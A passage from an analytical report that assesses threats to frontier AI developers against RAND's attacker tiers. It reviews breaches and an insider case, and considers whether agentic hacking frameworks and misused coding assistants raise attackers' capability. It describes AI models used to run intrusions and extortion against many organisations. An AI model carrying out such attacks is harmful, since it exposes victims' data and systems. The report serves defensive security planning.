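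OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. But a thief who wanted to know what a developer planned, or which research had worked, might learn more from an hour of executives' conversations in that room than from many gigabytes of code. Controls around the weights do not protect those conversations. A search limited the damage by finding the device within days of when prosecutors think somebody planted it, around 28 September.

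### What the intruders reached

| Case | Apparent tier | Way in | What the attacker reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by April 2023 | OC3 or lower | Not public | Staff messages about technology | Press report |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | OC1 or OC2 | Fraudulent text message | Contact details of OpenAI's customers | Developer's notice |
| Mercor, March 2026 | OC2 | Malicious software package | A supplier's data, perhaps including developers' training methods | Confirmed breach, unconfirmed contents |
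| OpenAI's Mac apps, March 2026 | Unknown | Malicious software package | A process that handled a signing certificate, but probably not the certificate | Developer's notice |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Perhaps OC2 | Flaws in outside business software | Salaries, transcripts, Slack messages, some customer details | Statements by both companies |
| Google, indictment of March 2024 | OC3 (insider) | An employee's own access | Trade secrets about AI technology | Indictment |
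| OpenAI's conference room, September 2026 | OC3 if an insider acted alone | Planted recording device | Possibly executives' conversations | Complaint; the accused pleaded not guilty |

Four of the five outside intrusions came through another company's software or systems, and the entry point for the fifth is unknown. A developer that neglected vendors because of RAND's low score for them would be ignoring the most common route in this record.

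Lapsus$ became famous for persuading help desks to reset employees' logins and for paying insiders for access. None of the seven cases is known to have involved either tactic against a frontier developer. The closest is the text message that deceived Mixpanel, a supplier. Developers' hardware keys and help-desk procedures may be preventing such intrusions, or the intrusions may have happened and stayed secret. Seven cases are too few to tell which.

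The attackers mostly reached things that many people need for their work, such as messages, contact details and business records, and not weights.

RAND had counted one or two leaks of model weights by 2024, involving models from Meta and Mistral. Both developers had already given copies to people outside the company, so these leaks are better evidence of the risk of sharing weights than of the risk of a break-in to the servers that hold them. No intruder is confirmed to have taken closed weights from a frontier developer's own systems.

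### How much silence can hide

Someone other than the developer usually made the incident public first. A newspaper revealed the 2023 intrusion, prosecutors revealed the two insider cases, a seller's claims drew attention to Mercor, and Cathedral reported its own break-in. OpenAI disclosed the other two, but both had begun at another company, which already knew about them. No developer in these seven cases found a purely internal breach and promptly announced it.

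Suppliers and other companies are no more forthcoming. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, noted on 1 April that Mercor was the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. CloudSEK later estimated that the LiteLLM attack had collected secrets from over 2,500 organisations. Many may have changed their passwords before anyone used them, and so had no further breach to report. Even so, a count of public admissions would have greatly understated the number of victims.

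The absence of a known weight theft is therefore stronger evidence against thefts by boastful groups than against thefts by spies. Lapsus$ boasted of its thefts while they were still in progress, and TeamPCP's associates taunted victims online. If the public would learn of 90% of thefts by groups like these and 10% of thefts by spies, the chance that three thefts would all stay secret is about 0.1% for the boastful groups and 73% for the spies. The 90% and 10% are guesses, but the difference would still be large if they were off by a good deal.

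On this reasoning, small and noisy groups probably haven't stolen a frontier developer's closed weights. The public record provides almost no evidence that intelligence services haven't. For quiet criminals, the strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, because selling the weights or demanding a ransom involves telling at least one other person.

No small group is known to have stolen weights, but defences may not be the reason. Developers may have stopped many serious attempts, or criminals may have settled for salary data and customer lists, which are easier to sell and can be used without expensive chips. These explanations imply very different levels of safety. Developers could help show which is right by publishing how many intruders each year reached an account or server with access to weights, and what stopped them there. A yearly total would help attackers little, and it would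 record the failed attempts that are missing from the evidence on Lapsus$.

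## Do AI tools lift weak attackers into higher tiers?

AI tools let attackers probe more targets in less time and for less money. There is less evidence that they turn amateurs into professionals. The official warnings of late 2026 also have little to do with deceiving and recruiting people, which is what Lapsus$ did best.

RAND defines its tiers by people, time and money, and software that does a hacker's work could reduce how much of each an attack needs. If "several weeks" means four weeks and "several months" means three months, OC2's lone professional has 4 person-weeks of labour and OC3's team of ten has about 130. A tool would have to multiply the professional's output more than thirtyfold to close that gap, and it still would not supply the contacts, infrastructure or insider that an OC3 operation may start with.

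Strictly speaking, AI tools don't move attackers up a tier. Someone with $10,000 and a few weeks is an OC2 attacker however good their software is. But better tools raise their chance of success, which makes the experts' feasibility scores out of date. RAND scored only current feasibility and expected something like this. It gave several reasons why the scores might be too low, including new infrastructure that makes existing attacks more accessible.

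An analyst could argue instead that a lone hacker who achieves what took ten people in 2024 has carried out an OC3 operation. RAND's definitions don't specify whether the reference teams have the tools of 2024 or those of today. The result for a developer is much the same either way, because defences chosen to stop a person with $10,000 may no longer do so.

If AI raised OC2 attackers' chance of success with a method past 20%, RAND's scoring rule would move the first defences against that method from SL3 to SL2. A rise from 30% to 70% would leave the recommended defences unchanged, even though the developer would be in much more danger.

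### More attempts

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. According to The Japan Times (2025), the hacker attacked them all within about a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. One person working for a month fits OC2's limits on staff and time. Even the smallest demand was more than seven times OC2's budget. A single payment could therefore finance a larger operation, though the demands don't show that anyone paid.

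By autumn 2026 attackers had free software for this kind of work. Security testers look for weaknesses in their clients' systems with "agentic" frameworks, in which an AI model runs hacking tools and chooses its own next step, and criminals had started using these frameworks too. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November FBI notice about one of them, ARTEX. Attackers had used it since at least August against banks, technology companies, governments and others. They took South Korean financial institutions' data on about 67,000 people.

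Another campaign in the notice resembles Lapsus$'s route from Sitel to Okta. After a compromise involving a cloud backup service, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of the service's customers. Lapsus$ got into the accounts of only two Okta customers, but the FBI counted attempts and didn't say how many succeeded.

Government agencies agree that such attacks have become more common. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December, the FBI described a broad shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" (*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, 2026). (A presidential order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning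 over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US cyber security agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These agencies see many incidents, so their agreement carries weight, but the FBI gave no total and named no victims or attackers.

Japan has published a count. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, released monthly figures for breaches through unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026):

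| Month in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October (1–16) | 830 | 51.9 |

There were 2,094 reports in six and a half months, up from 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

It is much harder to say how much of this AI caused. The October figure is a fivefold jump in the daily rate. That looks too sudden for a gradual improvement in attackers' tools, though a newly available tool could cause it. One break-in at a cloud provider can also lead many companies to file reports, and the Commission notes that a client and its contractor may both report the same incident. The figures are preliminary and count breaches that companies discovered, so they don't show how many attacks failed.

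In early October, Kuramochi, a security executive at LAC, doubted that attacks had surged. In an interview with 吉川 (2026), in *不正アクセスなぜ急増 原因はAIか、それとも…… 専門家の見解は*, Kuramochi attributed the cluster of announcements at the end of September mainly to investigations that happened to finish together. The Commission's later figures weaken that explanation, because companies have to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, regardless of when they announce it publicly. Kuramochi also said no public information showed that the attackers had used AI agents. On 5 November, however, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said attackers were probably using AI to study and break into their targets, according to 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起、低リスクの弱点も組み合わせ侵入か* (2026). Neither the office nor the Commission has said what share of the breaches involved AI.

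Cheap automation also undermines one of RAND's cues for placing an operation. RAND ranks untargeted operations lower, and puts even experienced hackers in OC1 when they "spray and pray", or attack at random. That made sense when someone attacking thousands of companies could spend little effort on each. The NCSC found that the new frameworks search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. An untargeted operation can now examine each company thoroughly.

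### Better deception

Cheap AI software lets attackers make more phone calls, but it doesn't necessarily make those calls more convincing. Finding out whether AI makes deception work better would require comparing similar attempts with and without it, for example by having two groups of testers, only one of them using AI, ask the same help desks for a password reset.

The public cases show criminals using AI to deceive people but contain no such comparison. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reports that criminals used AI to profile victims and create false identities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean IT workers who used AI to get remote jobs by fraud on a larger scale. This is a serious problem for a developer because an impostor who gets hired has an employee's access without having to bribe anybody. But a state runs that scheme,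 so the case is weak evidence of what a small group could do.

The Lapsus$ record suggests some limits to how much AI could help attackers. The group used fluent Arabic with the staff of a Middle Eastern airline and still didn't get past them. An AI system that gave every attacker the same fluency would remove one obstacle, but staff might still refuse to enrol the caller's device.

Better deception would hardly change RAND's table, where social engineering already scores 3 for OC1. It would do more to justify replacing SL1's text-message and app codes with hardware keys, and tightening help-desk resets, which the keys don't protect.

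### Greater technical skill

People who track these attacks disagree about who gains most from AI tools. The FBI said in its November notice that ARTEX let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Anthropic likewise said that criminals with few technical skills were using AI to develop ransomware, which had once required years of training.

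Others describe a gain for attackers who are already skilled. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, attributed the growing risk to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". In the full remark quoted by OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the August extortion case that one "sophisticated actor" could now do what might have taken a team.

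If Whitehouse and Klein are right, AI does more for OC2 professionals than for OC1 amateurs, and the gap between those two tiers may widen while the gap between OC2 and OC3 shrinks. If the FBI is right, the bottom of the scale most needs new scores. Both could be right, but about different tasks, because a tool can fully automate the search for known flaws and still require an expert to exploit an unusual one.

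None of these statements rests on a published comparison of novices working with and without AI. Testers have instead measured what AI models can do by themselves. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The designers had planted no flaw in the exercise, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

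The result is strong evidence about the models but only indirect evidence about attackers. An amateur might not have access to those models, be blocked by their safeguards, or not know what to ask for. But safeguards do little to restrain an attacker who runs an openly available model. The NCSC attributed the recent fall in attackers' costs largely to the hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones.

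AI tools would probably give a group like Lapsus$ the most technical help after the first login, since few of its members likely knew how to take over a user directory. The FBI said some intruders using ARTEX went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours, which is presumably close to the fastest case rather than the average. Nvidia, by comparison, took about eight days to notice Lapsus$.

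The tools also seem to make attackers better at combining methods, an ability RAND's table leaves out. The FBI says ARTEX greatly reduces the time this takes, and Japan's National Cybersecurity Office suspected that intruders had combined weaknesses that each looked low-risk. The table could therefore understate what an attacker with these tools can do, even if every score in it is right.

A rough judgement of the evidence for each method looks like this:

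| Method | OC2 score in 2024 | Evidence that AI now helps |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting exposed credentials | 3 | Good: the NCSC says attackers can find a forgotten key in minutes |
| Exploiting flaws that already have a fix | 4 | Good: the frameworks automate the search |
| Expanding access already gained | 3 | Fair: the FBI describes some very fast cases |
| Finding and exploiting zero-days | 2 | Fair: the models' test results, but little about attackers |
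| Social engineering | 4 | Weak: cases without a comparison |
| Outside firms (vendors) | 1 | Weak: one large campaign with unknown results |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | None in these cases |

The last row matters most for the attacker who bribes an insider. AI might help a hacker choose which employees to approach, but an employee still has to agree, and nothing in the recent warnings suggests that employees now accept smaller bribes or are more willing to take them.

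### Old weaknesses, found faster

The main argument against redrawing the tiers comes from the NCSC, even though it was among the agencies raising the alarm. It said in a November statement that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. It also said that established good practice would have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen.

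On this view, attackers have gained speed and patience more than skill. The NCSC described an attacker that "never needs a break and never gets tired of asking", which is close to the executive's description of Lapsus$ as persistent rather than elite. A tier scale that already accounts poorly for repeated attempts will do worse when software makes them. But a developer that has closed the ordinary security gaps is less exposed to repeated attempts, whether people or software make them.

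This is reassuring for developers that have applied RAND's lower levels thoroughly, but less so for those that have applied them almost everywhere. A human intruder with a few weeks would probably have missed an old access key in a forgotten code repository. An AI tool that checks everything is much more likely to find it.

The NCSC's finding is also based on detected incidents. The NCSC said that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and warned that later ones may be designed for stealth. A count of detected attacks will tend to miss the quiet ones, so "nearly everything" may be less accurate for AI-assisted attacks as a whole than for those detected.

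People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The NCSC judged in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want. If so, most criminals will use their extra capacity on whatever is easiest to turn into money, which is rarely a file of model weights, though a group that wants attention could target the weights anyway.

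### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same tools to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the developers of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in one month. These fixes protect only the organisations that install them, and an update can show attackers where to look in systems that have not yet installed it.

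Futurescot reports that the NCSC also hopes for AI systems that detect and contain intrusions as they happen, with "red" agents looking for weaknesses and "blue" agents defending. Faster blocking would greatly reduce an automated attacker's chance of getting in. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt a minute, and each has an independent 1% chance of success. If the defender takes three hours to block it, the attacker makes 180 attempts and has an 84% chance of getting in. Software that blocks it after five minutes would cut that chance to about 5%.

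David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. Autonomous defence is difficult partly because mistakes do more harm to defenders. A developer's own work stops if its defensive tool wrongly locks out its researchers, whereas an attacker whose tool breaks something at one company can move on to another.

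Frontier AI developers have an advantage over most companies because they can test their networks with their newest models before anyone outside can use them. That advantage is limited, since Cathedral's agents still found a way into Anthropic's business systems within 12 hours. AI also doesn't remove the need for a second person's approval or speed up a slow connection. A connection limited to 1 gigabyte a month restricts an expert and a novice using AI tools equally, unless one of them finds a way to raise the limit.

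### How long a score lasts

Official judgements have gone out of date quickly. When Horne spoke on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, and the AI Security Institute reported its result a week after that. The first statement concerns the exploitation of flaws and the second concerns AI-assisted attacks, so they don't contradict each other. But a developer that planned its year around the first would have had to revise its plan within a month.

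Withdrawing a tool doesn't restore the old scores, because the software can keep spreading. The developer of ARTEX took it down on 8 October, but ThreatRoundup reports a count that found 8,427 of its control panels visible on the internet by late November, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count doesn't measure the number of attackers.

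AI has probably not changed the order of the tiers, because stronger attackers use it too. Before the NCSC's statement, the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX, and Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a Chinese group that used Claude at nearly every stage of its attacks. A state with 1,000 specialists and a good AI model still outranks a teenager with the same model. But the teenager may gain proportionally more, because labour was the teenager's scarcest resource and not the state's.

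A developer's security label can therefore become wrong even if its security hasn't changed. RAND's list of SL2 measures was its 2024 estimate of what would stop most OC2 operations. If OC2 attackers have since become more capable, a developer that still has every measure on the list may no longer be at SL2.

RAND's newer study doesn't remove this doubt, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held their expert workshop three months before Anthropic described the extortion of 17 organisations and more than a year before anyone could download ARTEX.
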